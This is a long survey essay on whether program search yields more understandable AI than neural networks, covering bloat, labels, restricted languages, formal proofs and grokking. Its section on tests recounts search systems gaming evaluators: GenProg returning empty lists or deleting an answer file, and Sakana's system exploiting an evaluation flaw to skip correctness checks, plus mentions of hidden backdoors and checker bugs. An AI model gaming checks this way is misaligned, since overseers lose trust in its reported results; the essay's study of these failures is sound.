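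Flint describes search as construction without factoring. Trial and error works as well on tangled candidates as on tidy ones, so the computer doesn't need to divide anything into parts. Flint thinks this makes the solutions harder to trust, though he doesn't think it makes search any worse at finding them.

Suppose someone who has never heard of a sorting algorithm needs a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, and knows that a single wrong answer will kill people. They could train a neural network on unlimited examples, and it might pass every test. But there will always be longer lists and larger numbers than those tested, and even lists of ten 32-bit numbers have $2^{320}$ possible inputs. Before trusting the network, Flint would take it apart and write down what each piece does until he could see why it sorts.

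The other option is to write the algorithm by hand. A simple one goes through the list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass makes no swaps. No number is then larger than the one after it, so the list is in order, however long it is. Whoever writes this program knows from the start why it works. Flint compares only these two options. A program search would be a third, and it would produce Python code without an explanation of why the code works. Somebody would still have to work that out, and the difficulty would depend on how tangled the code was.

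Flint argues that a search that doesn't look for comprehensible programs will almost always return a very tangled one, because the vast majority of valid programs are spaghetti code. Someone stepping through every text file that contains a valid Python program would take a very long time to reach the first one that would pass review at a typical software company. Flint believes the same of neural networks. Even if training began with a well-organized network, each step would probably lead away from it.

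### How well the counting argument holds up

Genetic programming is a good test because its basic version doesn't favor any particular form of program. In Koza's example, the search found $((x+1) \times x)+1$, a tree with seven nodes. Adding zero to any node leaves the output unchanged, so there are seven ways to insert one "+0", 35 ways to insert two and more than two million ways to insert ten. In the late 1990s, Langdon and Poli concluded in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that programs tend to grow in any search that doesn't favor a particular length. Once the population contains a good solution, most new programs that score equally well are longer versions of it.

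Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, kept a program search running long after it had succeeded. The task has six binary inputs, and two of them select which of the other four the program should output. The population held 500 programs, each a tree built from the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR. In one run, every tree had a perfect score by generation 312, but the trees kept growing until one reached the limit of a million nodes in generation 5,355. On average, only 497 of the instructions in a tree had any effect on its output. In longer runs with a higher limit, some trees passed a hundred million nodes.

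The problem is smaller than the million nodes suggest, since a computer can identify and delete the useless branches. But a person can write the same function with 25 nodes, so even the working part of these trees was about 20 times larger than necessary. Langdon found no sign that the search had built the working part out of reusable blocks, and its details differed from run to run.

Search designers can reduce this problem. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues traced most bloat to the fact that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, and they designed new ways of altering programs that produced much less of it. Many other searches, including Levin search, are weighted toward short programs from the start, and a search that returns the shortest working program will never return a padded one. Flint's picture of stepping through all valid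 Python files gives each file the same chance, so it describes these methods poorly.

The view that program search is unstructured fits even less well when a language model proposes the code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 such runs, each lasting 100 rounds, on mathematical problems and programming contests. The best program at the end was typically only 1.33 times as long as the starting program on the mathematical problems, and about the same length on the contest problems. It descended from the starting program in a median of six steps in mathematics and four in the contests. The most common kind of edit was to adjust a number. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and spent 24 tries on each, tuning only the numbers. In 13 cases this matched or beat the best program of the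 whole run.

These searches evidently stay close to their starting program, so a well-organized one has a good chance of leading to a well-organized result. But the searches aren't entirely tidy. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the request that had led to a breakthrough, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically earned about three-quarters of the original score. Many different programs would evidently have done nearly as well, and the score did not favor the clearest.

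Flint's argument supports only a weaker claim, that preferring short or familiar code isn't the same as preferring understandable code. Flint himself makes the point about length, noting that people reason easily about complicated social situations but struggle with rings in abstract algebra, which have a very short definition. He suggests instead measuring the length of the shortest description that can use any concept the reader already has.

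Some very short programs are hard to explain. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram searched for rules that control a row of cells, each of which has one of three colours. A rule sets each cell's next colour according to its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule is a table with 27 entries, one for each combination. Wolfram wanted a pattern that starts from a single coloured cell and dies out after exactly 40 steps. The search changed one entry at a time at random and discarded any change that took the lifetime further from 40.

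Wolfram's search found many rules that work. Anyone can apply them by hand, but Wolfram couldn't find a mechanism in them, such as a part that counts to 40. The patterns they produce are complicated and just happen to stop at the right time. There are about 7.6 trillion possible rule tables, so specifying one takes about 43 bits. The seven key instructions in the program that OOPS found for the Towers of Hanoi are roughly as long, but anyone who knows the puzzle's recursive solution can explain why they work.

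In another of Wolfram's experiments, the search chose between two rules at every position in a grid, and the pattern had to last 50 steps. A person can solve this by using the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but random mutation usually found something much more complicated. A preference for simplicity would have helped, because a search that first tried the grids with the fewest uses of the second rule would have found the simple solution almost at once. The same preference wouldn't have helped with the colour tables, which all have 27 entries.

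### What it takes to select for understanding

If many programs score about equally well, some of them may be easy to understand. Flint discusses a version of this argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that a finite set of data can't single out one best model, so a large group of models will usually do almost equally well, and she expects the group to include an understandable one. Rudin's laboratory has algorithms that find the best short list of rules for a task. One such list, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, includes the rule "if more than three prior offences, predict arrest".

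This is compatible with the sceptics' argument. Rudin gets understandable models because she searches only among models of an understandable form, a restriction that may hurt performance on harder tasks. According to *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, an essay about deep learning, a slight preference for symbolic programs leaves the system almost as messy as before, while a strong one severely impairs it. The essay also says that sparsity, a related technique that forces most of a network's numbers to zero, makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient when there is enough of it to be useful. A preference of intermediate strength may work, but the essay doesn't identify one.

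Adding an explanation after a program has been found is easier but less reliable. Flint describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained neural networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, could predict each network's output. On one task, the tree's output matched the network's on only 85–90% of the test cases. The tree didn't explain the rest, and even when the outputs matched, it didn't show how the network reached its answers. Flint would rather have the computer produce a program and its helpful story together, with each shaping the other. When he wrote, nobody knew how to automate that.

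### Labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people overrate symbolic models because of the words in them. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) is a small diagram of causes. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. These words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the words, the diagram would make the same predictions, but nobody could tell what it was about.

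The same is true of code. A computer treats these two lines identically:

- `if season == 2 and not rain: sprinkler = True`
- `if v1 == 2 and not v2: v3 = True`

Wentworth argues that understanding a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world. Researchers do this with a neural network when they find a neuron that reliably responds to trees. They would have to do the same with a symbolic model, where a variable named "tree" needs checking as much as the neuron does. He suggests it's lucky that deep learning has pulled ahead, because an unlabelled network doesn't give people the false impression that they understand it.

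The argument applies best to quantities that the search itself invents. People decide what a program's inputs and outputs mean, and in a small language they also decide what the operations mean. Every piece of a FlashFill program is something like "first word" or "comma", so the pieces don't need labels. DreamCoder does invent operations. People could recognize one of them as the dot product because mathematicians had already named it, but an operation that matched no existing concept would have been harder to interpret.

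Wentworth was writing before language models were commonly used to propose programs. These models give variables sensible names and describe the code in comments, so a search can now supply labels. But a score based on outputs doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* used a language model to check whether each program carried out the algorithm in its own written description, so as to separate bad ideas from good ideas with faulty code. This check was necessary only because code and description can differ.

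Labels that people write can mislead too. While working on a small script, Flint got the error "403 Forbidden" from a server and took it to mean he had no permission. He spent some time changing how the script logged in before finding out that the server also gives this error when someone asks about a project that doesn't exist yet.

### How much there is to know

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Wentworth about labels but considers the title of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* too strong. In a comment on the essay, he suggests comparing how many unlabelled parameters two methods need for the same task. If a probabilistic program needs five and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some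 technical sense, but people can't understand either.

This correction seems right, and it explains why small examples are so persuasive. The programs people cite as readable, such as FlashFill's, usually have a few parts. Byrnes expects a system with human-level abilities to have billions of unlabelled parts, whichever method produced it.

Byrnes gave a reason for this in a 2025 comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay by the AI theorist Cole Wyeth. He asks whether the source code of an advanced AI would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If it did, it would also need an enormous number of other facts, with all their exceptions, and would be too long and complicated to understand. If it didn't, the source code would have to be a learning algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3. Connor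 Leahy, an AI safety researcher, has replied that engineers make complex systems secure by restricting how they build them, but such restrictions don't reduce the number of facts there are to learn.

Program search involves the same choice. The search procedure can fit on a page, but if the program it returns uses a lot of knowledge about the world, that knowledge has to be somewhere in the program. It may be in the code, in a table of numbers, or in something the program learns later.

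The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn had taken a similar position in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that networks trained on text are hard to understand because people write about everything that exists and much that doesn't. In 1a3orn's view, any other kind of model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be just as hard to understand at first. 1a3orn adds that researchers have already had some success with networks, such as editing a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

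Byrnes and 1a3orn both conclude that replacing networks with programs wouldn't help much, but they blame the complexity of the world, whereas Flint blames a method that never factors what it builds. Size can't be the whole explanation, because engineers work successfully on systems far too large for any one person to know in full. Flint points to search engines with billions of lines of code, which people built within a few years. Each engineer can understand one part in detail and rely on helpful stories about the others. To match this, a program search would have to find both the knowledge and a good way to divide it up.

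### A clear program that learns

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth considers an AI that begins as a short, elegant program, with clean code and careful comments explaining each choice. He argues that such a program probably could exist, but that it would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. He calls the argument "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

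Part of his evidence is deep learning, where a fairly simple training procedure produces a very complicated network. He also cites a theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. He further cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some specially constructed problems, there is always a faster program. A reader of the essay explains that the faster programs store results that the slower ones calculate, so the gain in speed comes from storing more and more data.

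Wyeth's most direct argument that programs look like noise is based on compression. Any pattern in a piece of data can be used to shorten its description, so a program that is already as short as possible has no patterns left. Wyeth thinks of deep knowledge as packing the brain with what looks like white noise from outside, though the right machine can run it.

The first stages of compression usually make code clearer. Replacing six repeated lines with a function shortens the program and also factors it. But people stop long before the limit of compression, and they keep things a computer doesn't need, such as comments and descriptive names. Real learners don't reach the limit either. Wolfram notes that neural networks still work when their weights are rounded to a limited set of values, so not every digit matters.

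Knowledge can also look like noise and still be understandable. A compressed textbook looks like noise, but anyone with the right software can recover the text. Whether people could unpack a learner's knowledge in the same way would depend on how much of it corresponded to concepts they already had, which is Flint's proposed measure of understanding.

Wyeth doubts that a short starting program would do much for safety once it had rewritten itself into something nobody could read. He thinks safety depends on what the system optimizes, and a simple algorithm doesn't necessarily make that easier to determine. Language models start with the simple objective of predicting the next piece of text, yet training could still produce a learned optimizer with a different objective. He suspects the simplest learning algorithms have the same problem. He does expect a deeper theory of intelligence to help,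 because designers could then remove needless complications and choose more wisely what the system should optimize.

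## The view that a restricted language and a proof can supply the structure

The sceptics' argument applies to searches that fix only a score and a very broad language, but searches can be more restricted than that. People can design a language from parts they already understand, or leave out the features that make programs hard to analyse. They can also require a proof that each program meets a specification. Each option has defenders, and proof in particular has had striking successes in 2026.

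### Meaning built into the language

Tan Zhi Xuan works on probabilistic programming, which models the world using programs that contain random choices. In a 2022 reply to Wentworth's essay on labels, Xuan agreed that programs found by search tend to have uninformative variable names. But programs also have structure, and in most of the systems Xuan knew of, researchers had designed the language so that its structures would mean something to people.

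One of Xuan's examples is a system by Saad and colleagues (2019) for modelling quantities that change over time. The search combines pieces of a language, such as "linear trend", "repeating cycle" and "abrupt change". Given ten years of monthly ice-cream sales, it might return "linear trend plus repeating cycle", which means that sales are growing and seasonal. The search returns many programs that fit the data, so a user can estimate the probability that sales are seasonal from the fraction of programs that contain a cycle. Another example, by Lake and colleagues (2015), is a language for handwritten characters, in which each program draws a character stroke by stroke.

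Xuan thought names were a smaller problem, because researchers had begun to use language models to restore sensible names to code that had lost them. Xuan also thought that using a restricted language of this kind would probably reduce performance somewhat at recognizing low-level visual patterns, but not at learning how the parts of a piece of furniture fit together.

Byrnes accepted all this for handwritten characters, but he worried about later attempts to build a program that models the whole world, from the usual colour of tyres to the right moment to try a particular inequality in a mathematics problem. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated, and he doubted that people could still follow its structure. He also did not see how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses when he thinks about mathematics.

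Xuan answered with three large, hand-built models: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and GLEAMviz, which simulate physical objects, light and epidemics respectively. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but Xuan considers all three far easier to interpret than a trained network. Xuan also conceded that program synthesis was still at a very early stage of building models like these.

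Byrnes and Xuan both think that a symbolic model would be easier to understand than a network that does the same job, but Byrnes again objects that "easier" may not be enough. Xuan's examples show that very large models can be well organized. But teams of people organized those models, so they are poor evidence that a search would produce well-organized ones.

### A plan to search for a readable model of the world

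Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, set out a plan for a structured program search in 2025. It starts from the observation that people cope with a complicated world by dividing it into parts, such as a body into organs and organs into cells, and thinking about one level at a time. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has this layered structure. If so, the shortest description of a large and varied body of data should have it too, because a layered description records each shared fact only once.

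The search would therefore look for the shortest program that reproduces the data, with length measured in a language people know, such as Python. This is meant to exclude neural networks, which are very long when written in Python because every weight counts towards the length. If an unfamiliar language suits the world better than Python, the program can define that language first, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to build up from Python in small steps that people can follow. Reading the finished program would be like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook together, which is hard but possible for people.

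One reader objected that some Python programs are hard to understand for reasons other than length, and that the tersest are sometimes the hardest. Wolfram's colour tables, which fit in 43 bits and in which Wolfram found no mechanism, are a good example. Ruthenis replied that part of the hope is that the real world doesn't require such programs. Another reader cited Legg's theorem that a powerful predictor must be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in one's head, yet people use it easily because they can find the page they need. This seems a good reply, since the theorem limits how short a predictor can be but not how well organized it is.

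The larger difficulty is that nobody has the search procedure. Ruthenis divided the work into three problems and considered the theory well developed for only one. That problem is finding the concept that summarizes many small variables, as "person" summarizes a collection of cells. Another, recognizing a known concept in an unfamiliar form, had not yet been stated formally, and work on the last, dividing raw data into comparable samples, had hardly begun. Even if all three can be solved, readable models may be less useful than ordinary ones. One reader guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a GPT-10 that people understood as well as they understand their own picture of the world would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

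### Restricting how programs are built

In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, Connor Leahy argued that engineers make complex systems secure by restricting how they build them. He says that proving a program secure can be fairly easy if its programmers used a suitable formal language and sensible patterns. Even a modest proof may be infeasible for a program found on the internet, and he puts GPT-3 in the same category.

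Leahy illustrates the danger with the Collatz conjecture. It concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and when Leahy wrote, nobody had proved it despite decades of effort. A program can contain this loop in three or four lines, and then nobody can guarantee that the program will always finish. Leahy's solution is to use methods that never produce programs that contain such puzzles.

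Some programming languages do this by accepting only programs that are certain to halt. Besides loops with a fixed number of repeats, these languages let a program call itself, but only on something smaller than it received. For example, a function that adds up a list can take the first number and call itself on the rest. The list gets shorter with each call, so the function must reach the end. The Collatz loop fails this requirement because its number can grow, as when 3 leads to 10, and nothing else in the loop visibly shrinks. A programmer can get it accepted by adding a limit, such as "give up after 10,000 steps", so that it always halts, though sometimes without an answer.

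Narrowing the inputs can also help. Computers have confirmed the Collatz conjecture for every starting number up to $2^{71}$, so a program that runs the Collatz iteration from a 64-bit number will always reach 1, provided it can store the larger numbers it computes along the way.

A guarantee that every program halts is useful, but it does little to reduce opacity. GPT-3 predicts the next piece of text by passing numbers through a fixed sequence of layers, so the calculation always halts. The Python version described earlier would translate easily into a language in which every program halts. A language that cannot express neural networks has to be much narrower, like FlashFill's, and its designers then have to show that it can still express what they need.

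In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced that it was looking for new low-level foundations for optimization, designed to be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed, and that its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main effort. MIRI had kept the work private by default, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers hit a fundamental obstacle or ran out of promising ideas. A small team's failure over two or three years doesn't show that the goal is impossible, but MIRI is one of very few groups known to have attempted it.

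### Trusting a program without trusting its finder

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, starts from a contrast between a mathematical proof and a brilliant chess move. People can trust a proof without trusting the mathematician because they can check each step, but they can't check the chess move this way unless they are good at chess. Skalse writes that to trust a neural network's answer, people must check the answer, examine the network, or have faith in the training process. He proposes that the network should instead write a program that people can understand, and that the program should give the answers.

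His example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't try every possible prompt, so they can't be very sure that it never will. Suppose the model instead writes an expert system, a set of explicit rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, recommend this treatment". If every rule ends with a treatment from a fixed list, a computer can check that none of the rules ends with homeopathy. The result holds for every patient, whether or not the language model was trustworthy.

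Skalse doesn't know whether an understandable program could do the work of a chief executive, for example. But he argues that if no such program exists, nobody will ever fully understand a neural network that does the job, because anyone who did could write down what the network does as a program. Looking for a new program is therefore no harder in principle than explaining a network, and it may be easier, because the program can work in a completely different way than the network does.

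One reader objected that a strong chess program must value odd features of a position merely because they correlate with winning. Skalse replied that "do this because it usually works" is acceptable if people understand what "this" is, and he allowed that some tasks may need a few opaque components. Another reader expected a large expert system to be a collection of special cases that fails on any new one. Skalse thinks the main problem with such systems has been the labour of building them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team of experts four years, whereas a fleet of language models might do a thousand years of work in a weekend.

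He also grants that the model must not hide a backdoor that the checkers would miss. This exception is serious because having people understand the program is a much weaker check than a proof, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing the backdoor. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models write nonsense proofs, because the proof checker is a small program that rejects anything invalid and makes the model try again.

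*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, including Xuan, 2024) extends the idea to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it won't. People would check the world model and the specification, but could treat the system itself as a black box if the proof succeeded.

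### Passing tests and meeting a specification

A test checks a program on one input, while a proof applies to every input the specification covers. For example, a program that finds the larger of two 32-bit whole numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and a computer that tests a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all. If the program is correct except that it returns 0 whenever the first number is 123,456,789, a million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of finding the fault. A verifier of the kind used in counterexample-guided synthesis would report a failing input.

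Program searches have exploited weak tests before. GenProg, a system from the late 2000s, uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. It deletes, copies and swaps statements in the faulty program, and favours versions that pass more of the tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about it. When researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it made the program return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with the correct answers stored in a file. One program deleted the file, and it and the other programs then got perfect scores.

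In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at about $8 each. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), by Qi, Long and colleagues, re-examined the repairs. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether a program reported an error when it finished, not what it output. With proper checks, GenProg's repairs passed the tests for 18 bugs and were correct for two. Most of the others amounted to deleting part of what the program was supposed to do.

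Using better proposers, such as language models, doesn't stop a search from exploiting flaws in its evaluator. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed that these programs ran common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Users who reran them found that one listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

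A proof would have stopped some of these tricks, but not all. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a verifier will prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A proof therefore removes the risk that a program fails on inputs nobody tested, but the specification itself may still be wrong.

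Until recently, proofs were seldom practical. In late 2025 the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) summarized a benchmark in which language models receive a formal specification and must write a program and prove it correct. The success rate was 27% in Lean, a language for proofs and programs, 44% in Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, and 82% in Dafny, which automates more of the proof.

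### Proofs for 123 software libraries

By October 2026 the scale was much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed random data to part of a library and watch for crashes. Claude proved that no data could make these tests crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and inputs under 64 megabytes, and establish that the program will exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test individually.

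The project is a problem for Leahy's argument, because the programmers who wrote these libraries hadn't restricted their methods to make proofs easy. Claude reasoned about the compiled instructions for RISC-V processors rather than the source code. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions took roughly 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, which no human team would have written. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. AI labour can evidently replace some of the discipline that proofs used to require.

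But "never crashes" is a weak specification, because a program that exits immediately satisfies it. A search with only this specification could return an empty program. The property is valuable for these libraries because people already use them and know they do something useful. It would be much less valuable for a neural network, which can give bad advice without any memory errors.

For two other programs, Claude proved something closer to correctness. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof could not show that the description itself matched the Python people use, so the researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the usual one.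 OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known oddities.

Everything outside the specification stays unproved. For the 123 libraries, this includes hardware faults, errors that arise when parts of a program run at once, and problems with code loaded while the program is running. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives a small example from another project, in which fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified code relies on. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

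### A proof that came before its explanation

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, then either $s$ is one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, or the real part of $s$ is ½. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

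In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, like the type that ensured two joined lists had the right total length, and a proof of the theorem is a program of that type. Lean accepts only programs that halt as proofs, because otherwise a program that did nothing but call itself would count as a proof of any theorem. Alpöge's proof is therefore a very large program in a restricted language, with a complete specification and a mechanical check, as this view of program search recommends.

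The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already checked carefully that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as part of the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The other checks were mechanical. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled, two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not an altered version, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

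Using several checkers guards against the kind of trick that fooled Sakana. A system that rewards accepted proofs will also reward a false proof that the checker accepts because of a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a number of bugs in Lean's core checker and in others during 2026, when AI models became very good at looking for them. Breitner hadn't seen an AI agent exploit one unless somebody had asked it to. He still built a new checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

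Nobody seriously doubts the result, but mathematicians are taking longer to understand the proof. Alpöge published no paper that explains the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had a written version about 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. Its November 22 draft has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. To learn why those claims hold, a reader has to go back to the Lean code.

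On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check. They also posted a "readable" edition of 300,000 lines. The fourfold difference supports Flint's point that the shortest program is usually not the easiest to understand.

By contrast, mathematicians had understood Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years before Claude turned it into a complete computer-checked proof in September 2026. Wiles's proof took 129 pages, and mathematicians spent months checking it by hand. Claude's version took 11 days and 13 million lines, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes. Wiles's argument is less mysterious than the other proof because people had already divided it into steps they could explain to each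 other, not because it is shorter, since the Lean versions of the two proofs are of similar size.

An explanation alongside the code doesn't necessarily help either, because it may not match the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of another announced result, about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI had released that result with both a written proof and a Lean proof, and the study found that the two didn't correspond.

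### Who writes the specification

For the Riemann hypothesis, certainty without understanding is a good outcome, because one line states everything the proof has to establish. Mathematicians would like to know more, but they needn't worry that the theorem is true in some useless or harmful way. Very little else that people want from an AI system can be specified completely in one line.

Deciding what to prove is becoming the main obstacle as proofs get easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, describes how Claude made a formal model of a piece of Anthropic's software and found enough bugs for 16 sets of corrections. They consider this a real success, but a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and they think the difficult part is now deciding what those should contain. Wayne, who teaches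 TLA+, a formal language for describing systems, adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that nobody can verify a property without first stating it. TLA+ can express "at most one traffic light is ever green", but a rule that the lights should manage the traffic sensibly would be much harder to write down.

Skalse's medical example has the same limit. "Never recommends homeopathy" is easy to specify if treatments come from a fixed list, but "gives good medical advice" is not. A system that refuses to recommend anything would satisfy the first specification without giving good advice. The general objection to relying on proof is that no one can yet write a specification for "acts well in the world", so any proof will be about something narrower.

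Dalrymple and colleagues reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety doesn't require a full account of good behaviour. A specification can rule out unacceptable outcomes without settling which of the others is best. It can also be cautious, forbidding some harmless actions to be sure of excluding the harmful ones. AI systems could help draft it, with people reviewing the result. For narrow tasks, such as translating code from one language to another, an exact specification may already be feasible. Because a world model can be wrong, they suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events depart from the model's predictions.

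This makes the specification much shorter, but it requires a very detailed world model. "Don't release a dangerous pathogen" is one sentence, but to apply it, a verifier needs a model that can predict which organisms would make people ill and how they might get out of a laboratory. People would have to check that model before relying on the proof, and the more of the world it covers, the more it resembles the enormous program that Byrnes doubted anyone could follow.

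## The view that gradient training is itself a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman hypothesises that deep learning works because gradient training finds simple algorithms that explain the data and are built from small parts that the network reuses. If so, trained networks already contain programs, and the remaining problem is to read them. Sceptics and defenders of program search mostly agree that a trained network is a different kind of thing from a program, which Furman disputes.

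Furman compares training with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, and even approximations take exponential time. Furman thinks gradient descent may find similar programs, though it works in a completely different way.

### A network that adds on a circle

Furman's clearest example is a small network whose workings researchers have almost completely explained. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

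The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the others, so it had evidently memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". The training error can't explain the jump, because it was already close to zero.

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network places the numbers around a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. Each number is 3.19 degrees further round than the one before, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees. Dropping a full turn, which is the same as subtracting 113, leaves 117.9 degrees. This is the position of 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113.

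The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

In the example, the cosines are 0.75 and −0.94 and the sines are −0.66 and 0.35. The formula gives −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine of the sum.

For each possible answer, the network then calculates the cosine of the difference between the sum's angle and the answer's angle. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. But on a single circle, the closest wrong answers get 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore uses five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart, and adds up the five cosines. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and no wrong answer would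 get more than 2.6.

To check that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five circles made the error much larger, and removing everything except the five circles cut the error by 70%. During training, the network memorized answers in the first 1,400 passes. The circles formed gradually over the next 8,000, but the test results hardly changed because the memorized answers still interfered. The test results jumped when the network lost those answers.

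The network lost the memorized answers because of weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps pulling every weight towards zero. The circles need smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or something similar, the jump did not happen. This agrees with the sceptics' claim that something besides the score has to select for an understandable result. Here people supplied a preference for small weights, and the method that satisfied it happened to be one mathematicians could recognize.

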